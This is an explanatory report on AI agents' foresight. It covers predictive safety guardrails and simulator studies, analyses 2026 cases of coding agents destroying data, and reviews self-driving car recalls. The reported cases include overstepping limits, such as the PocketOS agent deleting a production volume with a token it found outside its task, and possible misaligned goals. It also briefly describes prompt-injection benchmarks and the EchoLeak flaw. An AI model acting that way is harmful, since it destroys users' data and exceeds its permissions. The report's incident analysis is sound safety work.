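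Errors also accumulated when the model predicted several steps ahead. Ni and colleagues scored the predicted boards unit by unit, which is more lenient than requiring the whole board to match. At the fifth step, GPT-6-Sol scored 96.4% when it received everyone's orders and the true board before each prediction, and 83.4% when it had to build on its own earlier predictions. When it received only the agent's orders, the scores were 86.6% and 53.9%, respectively.

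The consequences for planning were larger. DipNet played one country from 500 starting positions, and a game counted as a success if the country ended ten phases with at least as many supply centres, the territories that decide the game, as it had at the start. This amounts to an outcome rule against a net loss of centres. When GPT-6-Sol simulated the games from that country's orders alone, 83.6% succeeded, but only 39.8% succeeded when the researchers replayed the same orders in the real game. The simulation therefore put the chance of breaking the rule at about 16%, when it was really about 60%. DipNet succeeded 65% of the time when it played directly in the real game, so planning in the simulation produced worse results than playing without it.

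Once GPT-6-Sol knew the other players' orders, it stopped overestimating how often it would succeed. It predicted success in 41.0% of games, and 41.4% succeeded on replay. The test is harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because the replayed country could not change its orders when the real board differed from the predicted one.

Ni and colleagues also measured the selection effect directly. They offered an agent up to 32 sets of orders per turn and used a trained model, given only the agent's own orders, to pick the best set. The predicted gain from the chosen set grew with the number of options, but the real gain did not. In a related test where the model was given every player's orders, more options did bring more supply centres.

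### Guardrails built on forecasts

Some developers use such forecasts to check an agent's actions before they happen. The checking program, usually called a guardrail, works like the safety filters on robots. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue for guardrails that predict an action's consequences. Most existing ones judge an action only by the current screen. Chen and colleagues describe an agent setting up a Python project that tried to change the computer's own version of Python to get the code running. The change looked like a harmless upgrade on the current screen, but it would have broken other services that relied on the old version, and repairing them could have meant reinstalling the system.

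SafePred first turns safety documents into a list of rules. For each action the agent proposes, a language model receives the current screen, the task, the rules, the last few steps and the agent's plan. It predicts in words what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the task in the long run, such as by creating a permanent obstacle. It then lists the rules that these effects would violate, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. The agent may choose any action that scores at or below a threshold. If there are none, SafePred explains the risk, has the agent revise its plan and checks the new proposals. SafePred does not simulate a long series of screens, because Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable. Unlike Cao and Bansal's robot filter, it also does not compare its forecast with the next real screen.

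Chen and colleagues report a safety score above 97.6% on two benchmarks, OS-Harm and WASP. On WASP, agents also completed up to 21.4% more of their tasks than with guardrails that do not predict consequences. The researchers also trained a small model on 1,500 examples from larger models, and it was about as safe as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

These results are weaker evidence about foresight than they look. WASP tests whether an attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions on a web page, and one of the two parts of OS-Harm that Chen and colleagues used does the same. A guardrail can stop such an attack just by recognising the planted instruction, and the overall safety score does not distinguish this from forecasting what an action will do.

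### A test of each step from forecast to action

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three settings. In the first, the agent acted without outside predictions. In "Prediction-Informed", it could consult a predictor and was free to ignore its predictions. In "Prediction-Constrained", a gate checked proposed actions, sent the ones it rated too risky back for revision, and checked the revised versions. The predictor followed SafePred's method of forecasting immediate and later risks directly.

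The agents worked in two environments. HarnessAudit has digital office tasks with limits on which tools, files and information an agent may use. IS-Bench has simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan, and checks whether the agent avoided hazards along the way and left things safe at the end. Four models each served as both agent and predictor. Each cell of the table gives three scores, in order, for no prediction, optional prediction and the gate.

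| Model | Office: safety adherence | Office: task completion | Household: tasks completed | Household: completed and confirmed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
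| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

On the office tasks, the gate raised safety adherence by 2.7 to 10.1 points for every model. Task completion fell by 8.4 points for GLM-5.3-Flash and 4.7 for GPT-5.6-Terra, and by little or nothing for the other two. Optional predictions did not reliably help, and two models had lower adherence with them. The smallest differences mean little, since three baselines for the same Qwen agent without predictions ranged from 76.8 to 78.8.

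The household results are worse. Agents finished most tasks, but the checks confirmed both success and safety in only 20% to 33% of runs. Excluding runs where a check gave no verdict raises that range only to 23% to 44%. The gate helped Gemini-3.7-Flash and seems to have hurt GLM-5.3-Flash. When predictions were optional, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the predictor on household tasks, yet its confirmed-safe rate was 5.5 points lower than without predictions. Predictions can't have caused that drop, so differences of this size between the other household scores may also be due to chance.

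The pattern held when a different model made the predictions. Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and used Gemini-3.7-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash to predict. Safety adherence on the office tasks fell by 5 to 6 points when predictions were optional and rose by 3 to 4 points with the gate, less than when Qwen predicted for itself.

Checking also uses many more tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. An office task used about 135,000 tokens without predictions and about 850,000 with the gate, or 6.3 times as many. Household tasks used 3.15 times as many tokens with the gate as without predictions.

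The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest because their comparisons differed. Chen and colleagues compared SafePred with other guardrails, largely on planted attacks, while Zhao and colleagues compared a similar gate with no outside prediction, on access limits and household hazards. Both found that a predictive gate can make agents safer when they use a computer. Zhao and colleagues also found that the benefit is uneven, involves trade-offs, and does not always come from the forecast. They did not test the strongest models available by December 2026, and Ni and colleagues ran GPT-6-Sol at low reasoning effort, so neither Zhao's study nor Ni's measures how well the best current agents can foresee consequences.

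### Risks that accurate predictors miss

Suppose 50 of 1,000 recorded actions are risky. A predictor that flags ten of them and raises no false alarms classifies 960 actions correctly, so its accuracy is 96%, but its risk recall is only 20%.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in real predictors. They gave seven models the beginning of recorded runs and asked whether a later action would be risky, looking up to six actions ahead in office tasks and three in household tasks. Models with fairly high accuracy often missed many of the risky actions. In several cases, risk recall, the share of risky actions a model caught, dropped sharply after the first action while accuracy stayed about the same. Some models recovered at later steps. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate the environments agents work in, had comparatively stable recall when it judged the later action directly.

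Qwen3.5-27B can judge an action six steps ahead either directly or by first predicting the steps in between. On the office tasks, when the model had the full rules, predicting the steps gave higher accuracy but lower recall, so a company that chose the more accurate method would get the one that missed more dangers.

Some risks were missed for reasons other than a wrong prediction about an action's effects. Beyond the first action, the predictor also had to guess what the agent would do next. In some conditions, it received only general safety advice or rules drawn from other tasks, and its recall on the household tasks was especially weak in those conditions. A model could correctly predict that water would end up near a live socket and still miss the risk because it did not know that the rules forbid this.

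### Meaningless warnings and verified ones

To test whether agents use the content of a forecast, Zhao and colleagues altered the gate's messages. In one version, they replaced the explanation with irrelevant text, such as "This workspace contains several folders and documents." In another, they inverted the whole forecast, so that risky actions appeared safe and safe ones risky. They also replaced the forecast with a real trial, in which the proposed action ran in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment) and the gate evaluated the actual result. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-27B on the office tasks.

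| What the gate used | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Forecasts with irrelevant explanations | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results from the sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Irrelevant explanations gave a higher safety score than real ones. The forecasts may still have been useful, because only the explanations changed and the gate kept its original verdict on each action. When the predictor judged an action too risky, the gate still sent it back to the agent, which had to try something else without knowing why. Blocking these actions was enough to preserve the gain in safety, but the agent finished less of its work.

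Inverting the forecasts also reversed the verdicts, yet safety adherence rose again, probably because the agent did so little. Most actions are safe, so an inverted gate blocks most of them, and an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule. Gemini-3.7-Flash reached a perfect safety score under the inverted gate but scored 4.7 for task completion. A safety score is therefore weak evidence of foresight unless the agent also completes its tasks.

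Real results from the sandbox affected the models differently. For Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash, they gave about the same safety adherence as forecasts, which suggests that wrong forecasts about single actions were not their main problem. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, replacing forecasts with real results raised safety adherence from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly raised task completion, so better prediction did make that agent safer. Gemini was also the model whose safety score fell when the explanations became irrelevant, so it seems to have used their content.

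Violations continued even with the sandbox. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that agents do not carry a verified warning through to their later decisions. Some of these violations may have a simpler cause. The sandbox shows only what one action does and applies only the available checks, so it can miss harm that takes two actions to appear and breaches that no check covers.

In one household run, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the first attempt and advised switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulation did not allow it. The agent acknowledged this and proposed pouring again. The predictor identified the strip as still live but rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the action. The run failed its safety check. Both programs had identified the hazard, so a more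 accurate prediction about the power strip would have helped little. The failure was in how they weighed the risk after the suggested precaution had failed.

In other runs, the agent took a forecast of no violations as permission to act. One agent consulted the predictor before filing a compliance report. The predictor found no violations and rated the risk at zero, and the agent filed the report without further checks. The evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule in that run, though the breach may not have been in the filing itself.

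A wrong forecast and an unused forecast need different repairs. Let $r$ be the predictor's risk recall and $u$ the share of correct warnings that lead to a safe action. The share of risks that the system averts is then

$$r \times u$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $u = 0.5$, it averts 40%, and perfect recall would raise this only to 50%. When an agent doesn't act on a warning, this suggests a misaligned goal if the agent believed the warning, and a wrong prediction if it didn't.

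### When the forecast is always right

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulator that accurately forecast the results of their actions. It copied the current state of a game or simulated robot task and ran the proposed action in the copy. The agents could consult it before any move. The four tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding the way through a building, handling objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto targets. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

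| Model | Runs that used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

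Only the two GPT-5 models did better with access to simulation, and only slightly. Llama-4-Maverick, which used it most, had the largest drop in performance. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting, average success fell further on all four tasks.

The estimated rate of misuse of the simulated results was about 15%. Agents repeatedly planned the same move without making it, misread results, or lost track of the task. They also tended to ask the simulator to confirm one guess instead of comparing several options. Runs with more consultations succeeded less often, though difficult positions may cause both the extra consultations and the failures.

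Larger models usually consulted the simulator less. GPT-5 used it in about a third as many runs as GPT-5-mini, and Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model used it less than half as often as the 32-billion one. The smallest Qwen model was an exception and hardly used it at all. Qian and colleagues attribute the trend to larger models' greater confidence in their own reasoning. That confidence seems only partly justified on the frozen lake, where the danger is an irreversible fall. GPT-5's success rate there rose from 77% to 89% with access to the simulator, although it used the simulator in only a fifth of its runs.

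## Reports of data destroyed by language-model agents

Qian and Zhao chose the tasks in their tests and recorded every step. When an agent destroys data in ordinary use, outsiders usually hear about it from the person who lost the data, who may have only the agent's explanation of why it happened. Four such cases from 2026 resemble the invented furniture shop case, though only one involved a clear outcome rule.

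### Links that led out of a test copy

In September, a developer used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyses historical stock-option data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the original working environment unchanged. The last instruction is an outcome rule, because it forbids changing the originals by any means. The first ten repair jobs went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy used for testing.

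Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the developer's account of what followed. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed these junctions into the live project and deleted files there. It logged 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer identified the other 48,218 as live files.

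The script processed about 540 files per second and finished in 103 seconds, which left little time for anyone to intervene. It also destroyed much of the project's local history in Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files. Git could still list the names of thousands of files but no longer had their contents, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The agent then sent an urgent message saying that it had broken something.

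If this account is right, the agent broke an explicit rule, but there is little evidence for the account. Antipov notes that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and the developer's original Reddit post was already gone when TechRadar published *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* on 25 September.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to the agent mistaking the junctions for real folders, which would be a state error. But in Antipov's account, the script left the junctions in place and emptied the folders behind them, so the agent may instead have known about the junctions and written the script to spare them. If it expected this to protect the live files too, it made an effect error. The script's code could help settle the question, because a test for junctions would show that the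 agent had considered them.

A simple check would have caught either error. Windows can list the junctions in a folder, and a trial run that deleted nothing would have counted 55,550 files, when the mirror held about 7,300. A list of file paths would have helped less, because each live file would have appeared to be inside the mirror.

A misaligned goal is a less likely explanation here than in the other cases. Deleting the live project did not help rebuild the mirror, so the agent had no apparent reason to delete it knowingly. It may still have cared too little about the live files to check for links.

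### A staging fix that deleted production

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On 24 April, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, an environment where developers test changes away from the live service. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane.

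The agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It used an API token, which works like a password for programs, that it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it also gave permission to delete volumes. The agent sent one delete request, and Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation.

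When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would be "scoped to staging only". It also said it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's ID, or read Railway's documentation on the subject.

If the reply is accurate, the agent mispredicted the result. It may have mistaken a production volume for a staging one (a state error), or it may have known that both environments used the volume but expected the command to affect only staging (an effect error). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, writes that agents often have a wrong model of the difference between production and staging, which fits either explanation.

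Crane says that the agent violated every safety rule it had been given, but the rules quoted in the post are narrower than that suggests. One told the agent never to guess, and the agent said it had guessed. Another prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a Git command, so the agent broke the purpose of this rule but not its wording. In its reply, the agent argued that deleting a volume was far worse than the commands the rule named. Neither rule mentions production data or deleting volumes.

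A wrong forecast also explains only part of what the agent did. If its guess had been right and only a staging volume had disappeared, it would still have deleted something without being asked to, using a token meant for another purpose. The agent may have valued finishing the task above staying within its permissions, which would be a misaligned goal. Or it may have assumed that it could use any token it could read, which is a mistake about its permissions rather than about consequences. One run is not enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

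The agent could easily have looked up which environment used the volume, and it could at least have learned from the documentation that the deletion was final. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another customer's volume deleted 11 days earlier, a Railway employee quotes the documentation as saying that the command permanently deletes a volume and all its data.

The first reports overstated the lasting damage. Crane, writing about 30 hours after the deletion, believed that it had also erased the volume's backups and that the newest recoverable copy was three months old. Railway later recovered the database, two days after the loss according to Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Railway (2026) has since made deletions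 of this kind reversible for 48 hours.

### A live database in place of a disposable one

In the July case, Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the developer of a personal website connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the incident to 28 July.

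The agent used Prisma, a tool that changes a database's structure through saved steps called migrations. It ran a command that compares two versions of the structure, and gave the live database's address as the address of the "shadow database". *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written by a Prisma employee, explains that a shadow database is a disposable database in which Prisma replays the saved migrations. Prisma wipes it at the start of every run without asking.

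The command therefore wiped all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 records describing software tools. Prisma then began rebuilding the structure from outdated migrations. Two tables disappeared altogether because those migrations did not include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

Antipov mentions no instruction that the agent broke, so this is a case of poor foresight but not clearly of a broken rule. According to Antipov's headline, the data was lost because the agent confused the live environment with a test one, which would be a state error. But the agent could have known that the database was live and expected the command to leave the data alone, which would be an effect error. The command is called "migrate diff", and programmers normally use "diff" for a harmless comparison.

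Prisma's documentation warned users not to use the same address for the main database and the shadow database, because this could delete all the data. Reading that warning and comparing the two addresses would have prevented the loss under either explanation.

Madden argues that such losses are failures of tools more than of agents. This is somewhat persuasive, since a person could make the same mistake, but Madden is promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database. Madden also argues that agents often bypass warnings to make a command succeed, but this command gives no warning.

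### A professor's lecture notes

The November case is the hardest to classify. *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Claude was supposed to renumber pages for William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, but deleted a year of his constitutional law notes and his current syllabus. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox. The agent apologised for deleting them through its "own carelessness".

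The task, the loss and the apology fit several explanations. The agent may have deleted the originals because it believed it had already saved renumbered copies, which would be a state error. Or it may have expected a command to replace the files' contents when the command actually removed the files, which would be an effect error. These facts also don't show whether Baude had told the agent not to delete anything. Copying the folder first, and opening the renumbered files before removing any originals, would have been an easy way to guard against both errors.

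### Explanations written after the loss

A language model generates an apology as it does any other text, to fit the conversation so far. By then, the conversation includes a record of the loss and often an angry question about it. The model can reread the commands it ran, but it has no record of what it predicted they would do unless it wrote that prediction down before acting. "I guessed" would be plausible after almost any mistaken deletion, so the agent's explanation is a hypothesis about the cause.

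Investigators can check parts of an agent's statement about a deletion. Crane compared the rules quoted by the PocketOS agent with Cursor's published instructions and the project's own rules, and found them consistent. Railway confirmed the delete request. Neither check can confirm that the agent expected the deletion to affect only staging. Confirming that would require something the agent wrote before it sent the request.

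In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's agent Antigravity, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, describes stopping a command and then finding an entire database wiped. The only explanation given is the agent's later statement that it had inadvertently deleted the tables while trying to reset an administrator's password.

An agent's behavior after the loss is somewhat better evidence of its intentions than its explanation. The July agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The September agent also reported the damage itself, though only after its script had finished. A well-intentioned agent would behave this way, and the behavior does not fit Abdelwahab's remark that agents tend to keep going after a mistake. It is still weak evidence, because an agent with a misaligned goal might do the same.

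Retelling can also change the apparent cause. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), includes an AI-generated summary that attributes the loss to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". A reader could therefore classify the case as a misread instruction. But in Crane's account, the agent guessed wrongly about a deletion that was not part of the task.

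### Records that would settle the cause

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) set out which records investigators need. They distinguish system factors, such as training and built-in instructions, from contextual factors, such as the task and the available tools. They also look for cognitive errors in what the agent noticed, how it interpreted what it noticed, what it decided and how it carried out the decision. They use "cognitive" as a label for observable faults, without assuming that agents think as people do.

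A state error would usually be a fault in noticing or understanding. An effect error could be a fault in understanding the tool or in weighing the options. A misaligned goal would also count as a faulty decision, because that category includes choosing or ranking goals incorrectly. An investigator who finds a faulty decision therefore still has to find out what the agent expected to happen.

The table applies their recommended records to the 2026 cases.

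| What investigators need to know | Record | Use in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent had seen | Prompts and tool outputs from before the command | Had the PocketOS agent seen which environment used the volume? |
| What it expected | Reasoning and messages from before the command | Did the July agent describe the database as disposable? |
| What was true | State of the files and tools before and after | Where did the September junctions lead? |
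| What it was allowed to do | System instructions, permissions and the source of any credentials | Had anyone told the PocketOS agent which tokens it could use? |
| Whether it would do the same again | Exact model version, settings and surrounding code | Would Baude's agent delete the notes if it knew that no other copy existed? |

The agent's reasoning before it ran the command is the best evidence of whether it made a wrong prediction or had a wrong goal. If the PocketOS agent wrote "this volume belongs to staging" before deleting it, that would support its later explanation. If it wrote that the volume might hold production data and deleted it anyway, the explanation would be false. Because recorded reasoning can be misleading, investigators may also need to rerun the agent with the mistaken belief corrected.

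Ezell and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they applied the framework to EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft's assistant Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private data. They could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or had recognised the difference and followed the hidden instructions anyway.

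Such records are often private or short-lived. Ezell and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on news articles and do not hold agents' activity logs. Developers may have the logs but have little incentive to publish what they find. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, though it kept some for longer and had agreements with some customers under which it kept none. An investigator who starts months after a loss may find that the developer has already deleted its copy of the evidence.

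### Why the reports do not give a rate

These cases show that agents can destroy data during routine work, but not how often they do so. Let $N$ be the number of runs in which an agent could destroy data, $p$ the chance that it does, and $s$ the chance that such a loss becomes public. The expected number of public reports is

$$R = N \times p \times s$$

Ten reports could come from a million runs in which one in 1,000 destroyed data, if 1% of the losses became public. They could also come from a billion runs in which one in 10 million destroyed data, if 10% of the losses became public. The second loss rate is 10,000 times lower than the first, and a reader cannot tell the two cases apart from the reports alone.

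The few uneventful runs mentioned in the reports give little basis for estimating how often agents destroy data. The September developer's agent finished ten jobs before one failed, but one in 11 is not an estimate of the failure rate, because the developer reported the runs only after the failure. The July developer wrote that older models had never wiped the same database, but did not say how often those models had similar access or ran similar commands.

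Counting entries in an incident database would not show how often agents destroy data. The number 1676 covers AI incidents of every kind, and the database groups incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first one reported. Estimating the rate would require a sample of all runs in which agents had access to valuable data, including those in which nothing went wrong.

Selection also distorts the apparent mix of causes. The headlines about all four cases quote or mention an agent's admission, such as *'I broke something'* in Fadilpašić (2026). Two more headlines from 2026 describe agents deleting home directories, the folders that hold a user's personal files. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent reportedly mistook the directory for a temporary backup and added "Sorry, typo". In the same site's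 *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the user was testing protection against this kind of loss. A sudden loss followed by an apology makes a good story, while an agent that quietly deleted a few files and hid it might never be noticed. Even a complete collection of press reports could therefore overstate the share of losses caused by honest mistakes.

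## Crash investigations and recalls of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars often leave the kind of record that the database cases lacked. Their software usually predicts where nearby vehicles and people will go before it chooses a path, so investigators can compare a logged prediction with what happened. Companies in the United States must also report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency publishes the completed forms, which have fields for the defect, its cause, the events that led to the report and the remedy.

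A company that files such a report issues a recall, but a robotaxi company usually owns its cars and can fix them with a software update. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, explained in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that it was notifying the public of an update it had begun installing two months earlier.

### Perception, prediction and planning

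Engineers commonly divide self-driving software into three stages. Perception detects objects and estimates their type, position and speed. Prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses the car's path and speed.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes these stages in a test car built by Uber. The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates accidents. Uber's software combined readings from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then used the object's typical goal and earlier positions to generate its possible paths, and changed the car's plan if any of them crossed the car's path.

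A perception fault is a state error, and a prediction fault is usually an error about others. An effect error would be a false expectation about the car itself, such as how well it will grip a wet road. Planning can fail even when the other stages work, such as by ranking a minor rule above an important one.

### Waymo's cars and school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses but then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed that December.

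The cars also had a rule against holding up priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, a car waiting behind or beside a school bus sometimes concluded that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the fault and of 12 related traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. Its engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in such incidents, and Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

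The sequence of events is good evidence that prediction was involved. The feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles existed before August, and Waymo reported that the behaviour appeared only with the new release. But the remedy described in the filing reordered the rules, so that staying stopped for a school bus now ranks above not blocking other vehicles.

A simplified model shows why this works. Waymo has not published its planner, so the numbers are invented. Let $q$ be the car's estimate of the chance that it is blocking a priority vehicle, $w_b$ the weight it gives to blocking one, and $w_s$ the weight it gives to passing a stopped school bus. The car drives on when

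$$q\,w_b > w_s$$

With $w_b = 10$ and $w_s = 4$, the car passes the bus once $q$ exceeds 0.4. If a new prediction method raises $q$ from 0.1 to 0.6 in the same scene, a car that used to wait will now pass. A better forecast would prevent this only in scenes where the forecast is right, while raising $w_s$ above $w_b$ prevents it in every scene, because $q$ can't exceed 1.

The rule about school buses is an action rule. To follow it, a car needs to see the lights and the stop arm, but it does not need to predict anything. However, a rule that did require a prediction could override it, so whether the car followed the school bus rule came to depend on that prediction.

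The case therefore involves both a possible misprediction and the way the car ranked its rules. The violation meets the counterfactual test for misprediction if a correct forecast would have shown that the car was not in anyone's way, because the car would then have stayed put. But the car had already reacted to the bus, and it passed because of how it ranked its rules. The forecast may also have been correct, since a stopped school bus will eventually drive on and a car in front of it may really be in its way. In that case, only the ranking was at fault. Outsiders cannot tell, because the filing does not include the forecasts.

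Later events also cast doubt on whether Waymo had found every cause. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations. According to The Robot Report, five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, sent on 24 November, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested.

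A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). The new ranking may not have covered every situation, or the cars may have passed some buses for another reason, such as failing to detect the lights. NHTSA is still investigating the causes.

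### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber gave investigators the car's data, and the NTSB published what the software had recorded before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
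| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions. It could not determine from a single position that she was moving sideways, so it usually treated her as stationary. If the classification then stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there usually would. In neither case did it predict that she would cross in front of the car.

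The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only from the person's observed speed and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. The crash therefore began with a state error, in which the software misclassified the woman, and this led it to mispredict where she would go.

A correct prediction could have come early enough for the car to stop. Based on the speeds and distance in the report, the car was about 46 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, ignoring any delay in the computer or the brakes. The margin at 2.5 seconds was therefore small, but at 3.9 seconds the car was still 74 metres away.

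When the software did predict a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed it to do this in emergencies because false alarms could cause needless hard braking. After that second, full braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the software was not designed to brake fully just to make a crash less severe. Instead, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

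The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor, and found that Uber had not properly managed the known limits of its software, including its inability to predict this pedestrian's path. To improve its predictions, Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. Uber also changed it to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a crash.

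### Wrong forecasts of other vehicles

The clearest case of a wrong prediction happened in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was driving along the centre turn lane, pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had passengers, and nobody was injured.

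Waymo attributed both collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion, caused by the lasting mismatch between the directions in which the two trucks pointed. The company does not say what path the software predicted, but the software may have projected that the pickup would travel the way it was pointing, as vehicles normally do. The recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), covered 444 vehicles. Two cars with the same software made the same mistake with the same unusual arrangement of trucks, which suggests a stable fault rather than a passing glitch.

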